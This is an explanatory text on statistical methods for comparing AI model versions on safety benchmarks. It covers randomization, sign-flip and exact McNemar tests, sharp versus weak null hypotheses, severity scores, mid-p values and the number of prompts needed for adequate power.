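| Which version runs first on each item, and so at what time | The service changed between the runs | One run does not affect another |
| Which server runs which version on each item | One server produces more failures | Each server runs the intended version with the same settings |
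| Which grader scores which response, and in what order | One grader is stricter, or grows stricter | Graders cannot tell the versions apart |
| Which single version answers each item | One version got the harder prompts | Time, server and grader do not depend on the version |

Even with coin flips, the rival explanation can be true by chance, but the p-value already accounts for that. Coin flips don't help with anything tied to the version itself, such as a different system prompt, a writing style the grader recognizes, or prompts chosen because the old version failed them.

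It is hard to guess in advance how much the time of a run matters. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) repeated 100 identical requests to a model acting as a judge at least a day later, and the model reproduced its earlier ranking only 78 times. The paper first called this "overnight drift". Further tests repeated the requests both within days and across days, and the median rate of full agreement was 80.5 percent within a day and 80.0 percent across days. On that service, at least, the variation was ordinary noise between runs, which the sign-flip test can handle without randomization.

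The order of grading may matter more. In *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged a series of items in one running conversation. When the clearly good items came first and the clearly bad ones last, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7 percent at the third position to 100 percent by the fourteenth. A balanced order produced no significant drift. *AMEL* notes that the rise may reflect the items and not the conversation, because the bad items came last. Still, a developer who has a model grade all the old responses and then all the new ones in the same conversation is taking a needless risk. Random order reduces that risk, and a fresh conversation for each response removes the shared history.

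The assumptions in the right-hand column need separate support. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) randomized the order of the blocks, used independent random seeds and sent every request separately. It states that these choices "support, but do not by themselves establish" the independence that its method requires. A developer can also check the schedule afterwards. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), which studies how the format of a written theory affects the program a model builds from it, audited its schedule and confirmed that a request's place did not depend on its format. Across 320 samples, no measured quantity had a correlation above 0.057 with the order of dispatch.

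The test must also swap labels on the same units that the coin tosses randomized. Suppose one toss decides which version runs the whole benchmark on Monday and which runs it on Tuesday. The two possible assignments give the same absolute gap, so the two-sided p-value justified by this toss is always 1. If the developer splits the benchmark into *b* batches and tosses a coin for each, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^b, which is 0.0625 for five batches and 0.031 for six. Tossing a coin for every item avoids this limit and requires little beyond some scheduling.

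### One version per item

Randomly assigning each prompt to just one version comes closest to Fisher's experiment, with prompts in place of cups. The developer sends a random 150 prompts to the old version and the other 150 to the new one, then applies Fisher's exact test, which counts how many such splits would give a gap in failures at least as large as the observed one if the version made no difference. If few would, this supports the claim that failure on these 300 prompts depends on the version. The prompts don't have to be equally difficult or a random sample of anything.

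But when both versions answer every prompt, neither can get a harder set, and randomizing the run order deals with differences in timing. So splitting the prompts between the versions makes sense mainly when each item can be used only once, for instance because a human tester would recognize the scenario the second time.

A random split also loses a lot of power because it gives up the pairing. In the running example, it would include on average 7.5 of the new version's 15 failures and 3 of the old version's 6. A result of 8 failures against 3, with 150 prompts each, has an exact p-value of 0.22, compared with 0.035 for the paired data. If each version's result on each prompt stayed as in the original table, only about one random split in seven would give a p-value of 0.05 or less. The split design would need roughly 820 prompts to match the standard error of the paired design with 300.

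### Which relabelings count

If the experimenter assigned the labels at random, the test uses every assignment that the chosen scheme could have produced, and the scheme can allow any set of assignments. For example, Fisher could have drawn the order of the cups from a list of 20 orders that mixed the two kinds well, and a perfect answer would then have had a p-value of 1/20. The experimenter must fix the list before the draw and use the same list in the test.

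A permutation test has no such draw behind it, which is why, as Hemerik and Goeman stress, its relabelings must form a group. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, show what can go wrong with just four exchangeable scores. The statistic is the sum of the first two, and the analyst considers three arrangements:

1. the scores as they are;
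2. the first score swapped with the third, and the second with the fourth;
3. the first swapped with the fourth, and the second with the third.

Both swaps replace the first pair with the second. If the first pair has the larger sum, only the original arrangement reaches the observed value, so the p-value is 1/3. This happens half the time, but a valid p-value would be 1/3 or less at most a third of the time. The list is not a group, because performing both swaps in turn exchanges the first score with the second and the third with the fourth, and that arrangement is missing. The missing arrangement has the same sum as the original, so adding it completes the group and raises the p-value to 2/4. A p-value of 1/2 half the time is the most the guarantee allows.

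Balanced relabelings, which produced the false p-value of zero in the earlier example with eight discordant items, have the same defect. Zhang and Zhao point out that the requirement is slightly weaker than forming a group. The sets of labelings must partition all the possible labelings, so that every labeling in a set leads to that same set. Balanced relabelings fail even this requirement, because the observed labeling does not belong to the set it leads to.

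Ramdas and colleagues also show how to correct the test when an analyst wants to use an arbitrary subset of relabelings. The analyst draws one relabeling from the subset at random, applies its inverse to the data, and then applies every relabeling in the subset to the result. In the four-score example, this gives a p-value of 1/3 only one time in six. But the p-value now depends on the random draw. Averaging it over all possible draws removes that dependence, but the false-positive rate can then be up to twice the stated level.

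Even random sampling from a proper group can make the test invalid if the draws aren't independent. To get a steadier estimate, an analyst might add the mirror image of every random pattern, a common technique in simulation. Ramdas and colleagues show that a similar pairing of permutations can have this effect. In a two-sided sign-flip test, a pattern and its mirror image always have the same absolute total, so using ten random patterns and their mirror images counts the same ten draws twice. If none of them reaches the observed absolute total, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Without ties, that happens one time in 11 when the null hypothesis is true, so the false-positive rate at the 5 percent level is 9.1 percent. Counting the mirror image of the observed arrangement as well changes the p-value to 2/22, or 0.091, and makes the test valid.

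## Does the test ask whether behaviour is identical or whether average safety is equal?

Every argument for swapping the labels starts from a null hypothesis under which the two versions behave identically on each item. Developers usually care only whether the new version is less safe on average. An update could make a model safer on some prompts and less safe on others without changing its overall failure rate. Hoeffding's theorem does not apply in that case, and whether the p-value is still valid depends on the scores and on where the items came from.

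### Two null hypotheses

Let u_i be the probability that the old version fails item *i* on a single run, and v_i the same probability for the new version. The identical-behaviour null is

v_i = u_i for every item *i*.

With graded scores, it requires each item to have the same distribution of scores under both versions. The equal-average null is only that

average of v_i = average of u_i,

taken over the items in the benchmark or over the population they come from. With graded scores, it compares mean scores.

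Identical behaviour implies equal average safety, but equal averages don't imply identical behaviour. Suppose the new version refuses ten weapons prompts that the old one answered, and answers ten self-harm prompts that the old one refused. The failure rate stays the same, but behaviour has changed on 20 prompts. The null hypothesis of equal averages allows any number of these offsetting changes, so a test that limits false positives to 5 percent when behaviour is identical might exceed that limit when only the averages are equal.

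Statisticians have argued about the same distinction in experiments since 1935. Fisher's hypothesis was that a treatment affects nobody, now called the sharp null, while his rival Jerzy Neyman's was that the effects average out to zero, now called the weak null. As Fogarty (2016) recounts in *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect*, Neyman suggested that tests assuming a constant effect could reject too often when effects vary, and Fisher questioned in reply whether Neyman understood the subject. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's complaint that Fisher's exact test is "a test of an uninteresting hypothesis". The test's defenders reply that rejecting the sharp null is still useful because it points to variation that later research can explain.

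### Pass-or-fail scores on randomly drawn items

For one common kind of safety benchmark, the disagreement doesn't matter. Suppose the items are independent draws from a population of prompts and each response either passes or fails. For a randomly drawn item, let A be the probability that both versions fail, B the probability that only the new one fails, and C the probability that only the old one fails. The failure rates are then

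new: A + B

old: A + C

If the rates are equal, B must equal C. A discordant item is then equally likely to count against either version, and because the items are independent, the discordant items behave like separate tosses of a fair coin, which is all the exact McNemar test requires. So the p-value of 0.035 in the running example is also exact for the hypothesis that the two versions fail equally often in the population, even if the update made some kinds of prompt safer and others less safe.

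The derivation works because a difference that can only be +1, 0 or −1 is symmetric around zero whenever its mean is zero. It also relies on the random draw, which safety benchmarks rarely involve.

### Pass-or-fail scores on a fixed set of items

If the developer's claim concerns only these 300 prompts, the items are fixed and the derivation no longer applies. The update reversed the model's behaviour on 20 of the prompts. If each version always responds to a given prompt in the same way, every run gives ten discordant items against the new version and ten against the old, so p = 1. The test can't detect that behaviour changed, because its statistic is a total and the changes cancel.

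The same cancellation affects the p-value when other items vary from run to run. If the two responses are independent, the variance of the difference on item *i* is u_i(1 − u_i) + v_i(1 − v_i). The sign flips, on the other hand, treat every discordant item as a fair coin toss, which adds exactly 1 to the variance of the total. The average contribution of item *i* is therefore the probability that it is discordant:

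u_i(1 − v_i) + v_i(1 − u_i) = u_i(1 − u_i) + v_i(1 − v_i) + (v_i − u_i)².

The first two terms on the right are the actual variance. The third, the squared change in the item's failure probability, makes the flip distribution too wide. For the 20 reversed prompts, the total never varies, but the flips give it a variance of 20, or a standard deviation of about 4.5.

A flip distribution that is too wide usually makes the test conservative, meaning it rejects less often than the stated level allows. Suppose each version fails the same 20 prompts half the time, and the versions never differ on the rest. The exact test at the 5 percent level then gives a false positive 2.3 percent of the time. If we add five prompts that only the new version fails, every time, and five that only the old version fails, every time, the average failure rates are still equal, but the false-positive rate drops to 0.1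 percent. The test also has less power to detect a real change in the average, because the changes that cancel widen the flip distribution.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, use the same identity to audit how often AI agents that make clinical decisions change their action when only the patient's demographic description changes. To measure the noise, they ran one unchanged condition ten times on 16 invented cases, and the agent's action differed in 8.7 percent of the pairs of runs. Because the identity squares the real effect, changing an action's probability by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the expected rate of disagreement. The number of discordant items is therefore a poor guide to whether behaviour changed between two model versions. The 15 discordant items in the running example could all come from response sampling, or all from prompts on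 which the update permanently changed the response.

Many benchmarks are partly random and partly fixed. A developer might set a quota of 100 prompts for each of three harm categories and draw at random within each. *Don't Drop the Singletons* (Heß and Schmidt, 2026) describes a similar contrast in paired experiments. If whole pairs are drawn at random, the flip variance equals the actual variance whenever the average effect is zero, even if effects vary. If the experimenter draws individuals and then pairs them by background characteristics, the flip variance can be too large. With quotas, the excess comes from the squared average change in each category, which is often tiny. If the failure rate rises by 3 points in one category, falls by 3 in another and doesn't change in the third, and 5 percent of items are discordant, the flip variance is only about 1 percent too large.

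Comparing variances does not give a guarantee at any sample size, but *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) proves one for a closely related case, in which a fair coin decides which member of each pair gets the treatment. With pass-or-fail outcomes, the exact McNemar test keeps its false-positive rate at or below the significance level when the average effect on those particular pairs is zero. The paper's general approach is to show that the flip distribution always has heavier tails than the statistic's actual distribution.

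The theorem applies only partly to language models. A developer who tosses a coin for each prompt to decide which version runs first is using this design, with 600 time slots as the units. But the theorem assumes that the response each version would give in each slot is already fixed, so its null hypothesis is that both versions would fail in exactly the same number of the 600 slots. Because responses are sampled, two versions with equal average failure probabilities will usually differ by a few failures. In that case, the variance comparison still suggests that the test is conservative, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

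### How often gains and losses coexist

With one response per prompt, it is hard to tell whether real updates improve performance on some items and worsen it on others. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, collected 50 responses per item from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used 900 items from three public benchmarks: 500 knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard and 300 instruction-following prompts from IFBench. They counted an item as reliably improved or regressed if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant under Fisher's exact test, adjusted for the number of items tested. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the procedure after each shuffle, at least 95 percent of the shuffles produced no reliable changes.

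All nine comparisons included both improved and regressed items. The last column below gives Xu and Wu's results when they randomly picked one response per item and model, as in an ordinary benchmark run.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in mean accuracy (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Single responses: better–worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 27–20 |
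| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 14–4 |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 42–19 |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 28–19 |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 6–10 |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 25–47 |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 38–22 |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 9–3 |
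| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 32–31 |

The bottom row is a real case like the ten-against-ten example. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, 32 of the 300 IFBench prompts reliably improved and 40 reliably regressed. With single responses, the changes split 32 to 31, giving an exact p-value of 1. Single responses can also exaggerate a change. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, they gave an estimated gain of 7.7 points, four times the 1.9 points that Xu and Wu found with 50 responses per prompt.

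Single responses also do not reliably show which items changed. Across the nine comparisons, Xu and Wu found 457 reliable changes. In 232 of them, the two single responses received the same mark, and in another 18 their marks differed in the opposite direction to the reliable change.

These shares may overstate what a safety developer would see. None of the three benchmarks tests safety, and Xu and Wu chose them because the models got many of the items right only some of the time. In the running example, both versions handle most of the safety prompts safely. The upgrades were also full model releases, and a small patch might change less. Each model also answered in its own block of days, so a change in the service between blocks could explain some of the differences.

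Still, changes in both directions seem to be normal when one model replaces another. If the same is true of safety prompts, the identical-behaviour null is almost certainly false before the developer collects any data, and the developer learns little by rejecting it. The developer needs a p-value that is valid for testing whether average safety is equal. The test comes close to providing one with pass-or-fail scores, but may not with graded scores.

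### A false reassurance with severity scores

Suppose a grader scores the harm in each response from 0 to 10, and the developer subtracts the old version's score from the new version's. On a randomly drawn prompt, the difference is +9 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The new version is usually slightly less harmful but occasionally far more so. The mean difference is

0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0,

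so average harm is unchanged.

With 20 prompts, the chance that none of them produces a +9 is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. All 20 differences are then −1, and only two of the 2^20 sign patterns have an absolute total that large. The p-value is about 0.000002, and the developer concludes that the new version is safer. As a test of the average, the test therefore has a false positive rate of at least 12 percent. Lowering the significance level to 0.1 percent would not help much, because samples with no severe failures give the smallest p-values and the test would still reject in all of these cases.

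The rejection is correct for a test of identical behaviour, because the two versions do behave differently, but it is not evidence about average harm.

The error shrinks as the number of items grows. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that the variance of the flip distribution approaches the mean squared difference, which equals the actual variance when the mean is zero. Both distributions also become nearly normal, so the false-positive rate approaches the stated level. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves a similar large-sample result, even for very skewed scores. With 300 prompts and the same two possible differences, the false-positive rate is about 6 percent.

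But a benchmark of 300 prompts may still behave like a small one, because often most of the score differences are zero. Suppose each prompt has a 6 percent chance of a difference of −1 and a 1 in 150 chance of a difference of +9, and otherwise the two scores are equal. The mean difference is again zero, and about 20 of the 300 differences will be nonzero. The chance that no +9 appears is 13 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the new version tests as significantly safer.

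The symmetry assumption is easy to overlook. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which compares ways of giving language models feedback on R code, uses a sign-flip test of whether the mean difference over a population of tasks is zero. It says that the test needs only the symmetry implied by this null hypothesis, but a zero mean implies symmetry only if the differences are limited to +1, 0 and −1. The paper also repeats each test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size before comparing the positive and negative ones. This is a useful check on whether the result depends on a few extreme values, but the Wilcoxon test also assumes symmetry, and it too would reject if all 20 differences were −1.

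One remedy is to choose a severity threshold in advance, such as a score of 8, and count only responses at or above it as failures. Each response then either passes or fails, and for randomly drawn items the exact test is valid for the rate of severe failures. In the 20-prompt example, if only the +9 differences involve responses that reach the threshold, a sample with no +9 differences has no discordant items, so p = 1. The method ignores milder harm and cannot reveal severe failures that the sample missed, but it prevents many small improvements from producing a reassuring p-value about severe harm.

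### Studentized statistics

The standard repair for a permutation test of averages is to studentize the statistic (divide the gap by its estimated standard error) and recompute both the gap and the standard error for every relabeling. Wu and Ding (2018) recommend this in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* because the test stays exact under the sharp null and, in large samples, keeps its false-positive rate at or below the significance level under the weak null. *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) proves a comparable result for two independent samples.

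For an ordinary paired comparison, though, studentizing changes nothing. Let T be the total of the *n* differences and Q the sum of their squares. The usual t-statistic, which is the mean difference divided by its standard error, satisfies

t² = (n − 1)T² / (nQ − T²).

Flipping signs does not change Q, so ranking the sign patterns by absolute t gives the same order as ranking them by absolute total, and the p-value is identical. In the severity example, the studentized test still gives a false positive 12 percent of the time.

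Studentizing does help when the two versions answer separate sets of prompts of different sizes. Suppose the old version answered 250 prompts and the new one answered 50 others. Their mean harm scores are equal in the population, but the standard deviation is 1 for the old version and 3 for the new. The actual variance of the gap between the two sample means is

3²/50 + 1²/250 = 0.184.

Shuffling all 300 scores between the groups mixes the two distributions, and the variance of the shuffled gap is approximately

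3²/250 + 1²/50 = 0.056.

The shuffled gaps vary too little, so a nominal 5 percent test rejects about 28 percent of the time, and collecting more prompts in the same proportions does not help. In large samples, the studentized test corrects this. Giving each version the same number of prompts also corrects it, because the shuffled gaps then vary as much as the actual gap would across repeated samples. The problem does not arise with pass-or-fail scores, because equal failure rates imply equal score variances.

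### Has any item become less safe?

A one-sided test can support a conclusion about individual items without assuming that the items are a random sample. Caughey and colleagues show that many randomization tests designed for the sharp null are also valid for a "bounded" null, which states that the treatment harmed nobody but may have helped any number of people by any amount. Rejecting the bounded null means concluding that the treatment harmed at least one person.

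For pass-or-fail scores, the corresponding hypothesis is that no item became less safe, or v_i ≤ u_i for every *i*. If the responses are independent, the probability that only the new version fails item *i* is v_i(1 − u_i), and the probability that only the old one fails it is u_i(1 − v_i). Under the hypothesis, the first can't exceed the second, so for each discordant item, the chance that the new version is the one that failed is at most one half. The probability that the new version failed 12 or more of 15 discordant items is therefore at most the probability of 12 or more heads in 15 fair coin flips, which is 576/32,768, or 0.018. A developer who chose the one-sided test in advance can conclude that at least one of the 300 prompts became less safe.

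The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the number of prompts on which the new version is less safe. Suppose there are *k* of them. If the developer knew which ones, they could leave them out and test the rest. Since they don't, they assume the worst case, in which all *k* are among the 12 discordant items that count against the new version.

- Removing one leaves a split of 11 to 3, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029.
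- Removing two leaves 10 to 3, with p = 0.046.
- Removing three leaves 9 to 3, with p = 0.073.

At the 5 percent level, the data show that at least three prompts became less safe. This bound is lower than the 12 items that counted against the new version because some of those could be due to response sampling. The bound does not show whether average safety fell, since other prompts could have become safer.

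For numerical outcomes, Caughey and colleagues can also bound the size of the effects. They reanalyzed a study of chromosome damage in 20 people exposed to benzene and 20 matched controls. With 90 percent confidence, at least 9 of the 40 people had an individual effect of 5 or more on the study's scale. A similar method might show how many prompts' severity scores worsened by at least a chosen number of points.

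Caughey and colleagues' guarantee comes entirely from random assignment, so the benzene result assumes that exposure was as good as random within the matched sample. They treat each person's outcomes with and without treatment as fixed. A hypothesis about fixed outcomes would be wrong for a model that samples its responses, since even two identical versions would differ on some prompts by chance. The bound of three prompts therefore concerns failure probabilities. It requires independent responses, and running conditions and grading that do not favour either version. If the grader is harsher on the new version's style, the "less safe" prompts may only be ones where it graded that version more strictly.

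## How small a change can a few hundred items detect?

Controlling false positives is of limited use if the test rarely detects a version that has become less safe. For pass-or-fail scores, power depends on the number of discordant items, which one version passes and the other fails, and two versions that handle most prompts safely produce few of them. On 300 prompts, an observed gap of less than 2 percentage points can never be significant in a two-sided exact test at the 5 percent level, and the test often misses a true gap of 3 points.

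### The six-item minimum

Items on which the versions agree do not affect the exact p-value. With *m* discordant items there are 2^m equally likely sign patterns. The most extreme result, in which all *m* items count against the same version, has one mirror image, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

2 / 2^m = 2^(1−m).

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625 with five discordant items (items on which the two versions' results differ) and 0.031 with six. With five or fewer, no result is significant at the 5 percent level, even if the new version does worse on all of them and the benchmark has thousands of other items. A one-sided test chosen in advance needs at least five discordant items to reach significance.

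This limit affected a comparison in *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark tests whether AI agents carry out authorized requests and refuse unauthorized ones, using 135 pairs of scenarios in three groups of 45. In one group, Siu and colleagues added a label showing who had written each document, and Grok 4.20 then completed five fewer of the 45 authorized requests, a drop of 11 points. All five discordant items were requests that Grok completed only without the label, but the exact p-value was 0.0625. Siu and colleagues call comparisons with so few discordant items "statistically uninformative".

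With more discordant items, a split need not be unanimous to be significant, but one version's lead generally has to be larger. For each number of discordant items, the table gives the most even split that is significant at the 5 percent level. The last column gives the test's actual false-positive rate for that number of items.

| Discordant items | Least lopsided significant split | Gap on 300 items (points) | False-positive rate |
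|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | 0% |
| 6 | 6–0 | 2.0 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 8–0 | 2.7 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 2.3 | 3.9% |
| 15 | 12–3 | 3.0 | 3.5% |
| 16 | 13–3 | 3.3 | 2.1% |
| 30 | 21–9 | 4.0 | 4.3% |

The running example's split of 12 to 3 is only just significant. A split of 11 to 4 would have given a p-value of 0.118.

Many safety benchmarks have a few hundred items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists 250 prompts in XSTest, 400 in HarmBench, 520 in AdvBench and 2,100 in SafetyBench. Six discordant items are 2.4 percent of XSTest and 1.2 percent of AdvBench. Some tests are much smaller. *Phantom Gains* (2026), which audits models that train on their own output, first measured refusals with ten prompts and found a drop of 10 percentage points, or one prompt. The drop did not replicate with 50 prompts.

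Rare failures make the minimum of six failures hard to reach. Suppose the old version is safe on every prompt and the new one fails on 1 percent of them. A benchmark of 300 prompts will then produce three failures on average, and the chance of six or more is 8 percent. The developer would need about 790 prompts to raise that chance to 80 percent.

### Discordant items that are only noise

Some discordant items appear even when the model hasn't changed. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran an unchanged model with random sampling turned off. Rounding differences in the hardware still changed the mark on 1.3 percent of items, and on up to 2.8 percent when the researchers also changed the computer or the serving software. On 300 prompts, those rates would produce four to eight discordant items. *SafeStart* (2026), which applies the exact McNemar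 test to 472 harmful requests, compared seven unchanged models with their own reruns. The net change in the rate of harmful responses never exceeded 2.75 points, or 13 prompts, in 84 comparisons.

This kind of noise favours neither version on average, so it doesn't invalidate the test. But it makes a real change harder to detect, because it adds discordant items in both directions, which obscure the harmful changes.

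Kübler and colleagues also show that, in the normal approximation, removing every item on which the models agree leaves power unchanged. They therefore recommend saving money by dropping items whose marks are unlikely to change. To find such items, they ran one model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and its mark never changed on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions cut the benchmark by almost half but kept 86 percent of the changed marks in one comparison and 89 percent in another.

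Copying this is risky for a safety developer, because a new kind of failure would appear on the prompts that the old version always handles safely. Those make up nearly all of most safety benchmarks.

### How many items to plan for

Let *b* be the probability that only the new version fails a randomly drawn item, and *c* the probability that only the old one does. The true gap is b − c. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard sample-size formula for paired comparisons, which in this notation is

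N = (z₁ + z₂)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power, so the first factor is about 7.85. The expression in square brackets is the variance of the difference on one item.

Suppose 4 percent of items fail only on the new version and 1 percent only on the old one, as in the running example. The variance is 0.05 − 0.03² = 0.0491, and

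N = 7.85 × 0.0491 / 0.0009 ≈ 428.

With 300 items, the same approximation gives a power of 65 percent. The exact test's power, found by adding up the probabilities of all significant tables, is 58 percent. So a developer whose new version really fails 3 percentage points more often would miss the change about four times in ten. If the failure rates are 5 and 1 percent, about 287 items are enough according to the formula.

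| Only new fails | Only old fails | Items for 80% power (formula) | Power with 300 items (formula) | Power with 300 items (exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 287 | 82% | 79% |
| 4% | 1% | 428 | 65% | 58% |
| 3% | 0% | 254 | 86% | 89% |
| 2% | 1% | 2,347 | 17% | 9% |
| 1% | 0% | 777 | 41% | 8% |

The second and third rows both have a gap of 3 points, but the second needs many more items because some of its discordant items cancel out. The formula can greatly overstate power when failures are rare. In the bottom row, it gives a power of 41 percent, but the exact test can reject only when there are six or more failures, which happens in 8 percent of cases.

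A one-sided test reduces z₁ to 1.64 and the number of items required in the second row from 428 to about 337. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether a model has become worse. A developer who does the same cannot use the test to conclude that the new version is safer.

The developer has to guess *b* and *c* before running the test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests estimating them from separate validation data or from earlier comparisons of similar models. It also recommends replacing the formula with a simulation, which works for any test, including the exact one. The developer generates many artificial data sets with the assumed rates, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant.

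Published power figures often assume that each model answers a separate set of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that the power to detect a halving of a 1 percent rate of unsafe responses ranges from 15 percent with XSTest to 59 percent with SafetyBench. A two-sided test would need about 4,670 prompts per model to reach 80 percent power. Likewise, *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-using agents leak private information, reports that its 117 items can detect differences of 11.7 points.

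Pairing helps only to the extent that the two versions fail on the same prompts. If their failures are unrelated, the paired formula also gives 4,670 prompts. In the best case, the less safe version fails every prompt that the safer one fails, and about 1,560 prompts are enough, which is still almost four times the size of HarmBench.

Some popular calculators return the sample size for two separate groups. Kotawala warns that multiplying that number by one minus the correlation between the models' results can give the wrong sample size for a paired comparison. In Kotawala's example, the correct number is 1,028 items, but this method gives 515 with three of the five calculators and textbook formulas compared.

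### An old problem in language research

Well before today's safety benchmarks, Card and colleagues found the same shortage of data in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that researchers used to rank models. They estimated the smallest improvement over the best existing model that McNemar's test would detect with 80 percent power. For the smallest task, WNLI, with 147 items, the smallest detectable improvement was 5.3 points, while published improvements averaged 1.7. Two tasks with more than 1,700 items each were also too small to detect typical published improvements with that power. They estimated that only 46 percent of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

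Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the true change, because smaller gaps don't reach significance. In the table's row for 2 and 1 percent, the true gap is 1 point, but a significant result on 300 items requires a gap of at least 2 points. Every significant result in the right direction is therefore at least twice the true change. A developer who gets one has evidence that safety has declined but a poor estimate of how much.

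### Why the exact test rejects too rarely

The false-positive rates in the first table are all below 5 percent because the test rejects either all the patterns in a tie or none of them. With 15 discordant items, also rejecting at an 11–4 split would raise the rate from 3.5 to 11.8 percent. These jumps are largest when there are few discordant items. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact test's average false-positive rate was only 0.9 percent with 10 to 30 pairs in total.

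The mid-p value reduces this conservatism by counting only half the probability of results exactly as extreme as the observed one. In the running example, 1,152 of the 32,768 sign patterns are at least as lopsided as 12–3, and 910 of those split exactly 12–3 or 3–12. Counting only half of the 910 leaves 697, so the mid-p value is 697/32,768, or 0.021, while the ordinary p-value is 0.035.

However, the mid-p test lacks the exact test's guarantee that the false-positive rate will not exceed 5 percent. When five discordant items all count against the same version, the mid-p value is 0.031 and the test rejects, although two equally safe versions would produce such a split 6.25 percent of the time. With 16 discordant items, the test rejects at a split of 12 to 4, where the mid-p value is 0.049, and its false-positive rate is 7.7 percent, the same as for the normal approximation.

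The false positive rate of a mid-p test at the 0.05 level can exceed 5 percent, but it can't exceed 10 percent. An ordinary p-value counts the full probability of outcomes tied with the observed one, while a mid-p value counts half, so the ordinary p-value is at most twice as large. A mid-p value of 0.05 or less therefore implies an ordinary p-value of 0.10 or less, which happens at most 10 percent of the time under the null hypothesis. *Testing with p\*-values* (Ruodu Wang, 2020) proves the same bound for a much wider class of statistics.

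### Guaranteed or approximately right?

Statisticians disagree about whether the guarantee is worth the loss of power. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019), a review of tests for two separate samples, describes mid-p methods as "sacrificing validity" to improve accuracy and recommends them only where validity is not vital. Kübler and colleagues, writing about language models, similarly call correct control of false positives "a necessary condition for a useful test".

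Some statisticians prefer an error rate close to 5 percent to one guaranteed to be below it. *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests* (2011) quotes the statisticians Agresti and Gottard, who find it "more sensible" to use a method whose actual error rate is closer to the stated one. Fagerland and colleagues, who advise against the exact McNemar test, found that the mid-p test's error rate never exceeded 5 percent in their scenarios and that the test needed fewer pairs. When the two success rates differed by 25 points, the mid-p test reached 80 percent power with an average of 43 pairs, while the exact test needed 49.

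Much of the disagreement is about which error rate matters. If each of 300 items independently has a 5 percent chance of being discordant, the mid-p test produces false positives 4.6 percent of the time and the exact test 2.7 percent, averaged over the possible numbers of discordant items. A developer who will compare many versions therefore has reason to prefer the mid-p test. But when exactly 16 items are discordant, the false positive rate is 7.7 percent for the mid-p test and 2.1 percent for the exact test.

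Some exact tests are less conservative. Fagerland and colleagues describe an "unconditional" test that considers every table the full number of pairs could have produced and takes the largest p-value over all possible rates of discordance. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.7 percent in their scenarios, slightly above the mid-p test's 3.5, and is guaranteed not to exceed 5 percent. However, the guarantee covers the overall rate, not the rate for each number of discordant items, and the test is harder to compute. For two separate samples, *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) reports an exact test with about as much power as near-exact ones in trials of up to 300 participants. The paper also calls the choice of how much excess error to accept "subjective".

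In a safety comparison, the exact test is conservative about concluding that the new version is worse, so a developer who relies on it will delay fewer good models but release more bad ones. A developer who considers releasing a bad model the more serious mistake can decide in advance to use the exact test at the 10 percent level. The test will then reject whenever the mid-p value is 0.05 or less, and sometimes when it is higher, and the developer can openly state a maximum false-positive rate of 10 percent.

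### Little difference at 500 items, more when failures are rare

Kotawala's simulations suggest that the choice of test matters less on larger benchmarks. Kotawala simulated pairs of models on 500 items, with accuracies from 0.5 to 0.9 and varying correlation, and compared five tests: McNemar's test with and without the continuity correction, the exact test, the mid-p test and a paired bootstrap. All five had false-positive rates within 1.1 points of 5 percent. When the gap between the models was large enough for a theoretical power of 80 percent, the exact test's median power was 76 percent and the mid-p test's was 79 percent. In the worst case, the exact test's power was about 10 points from 80 percent.

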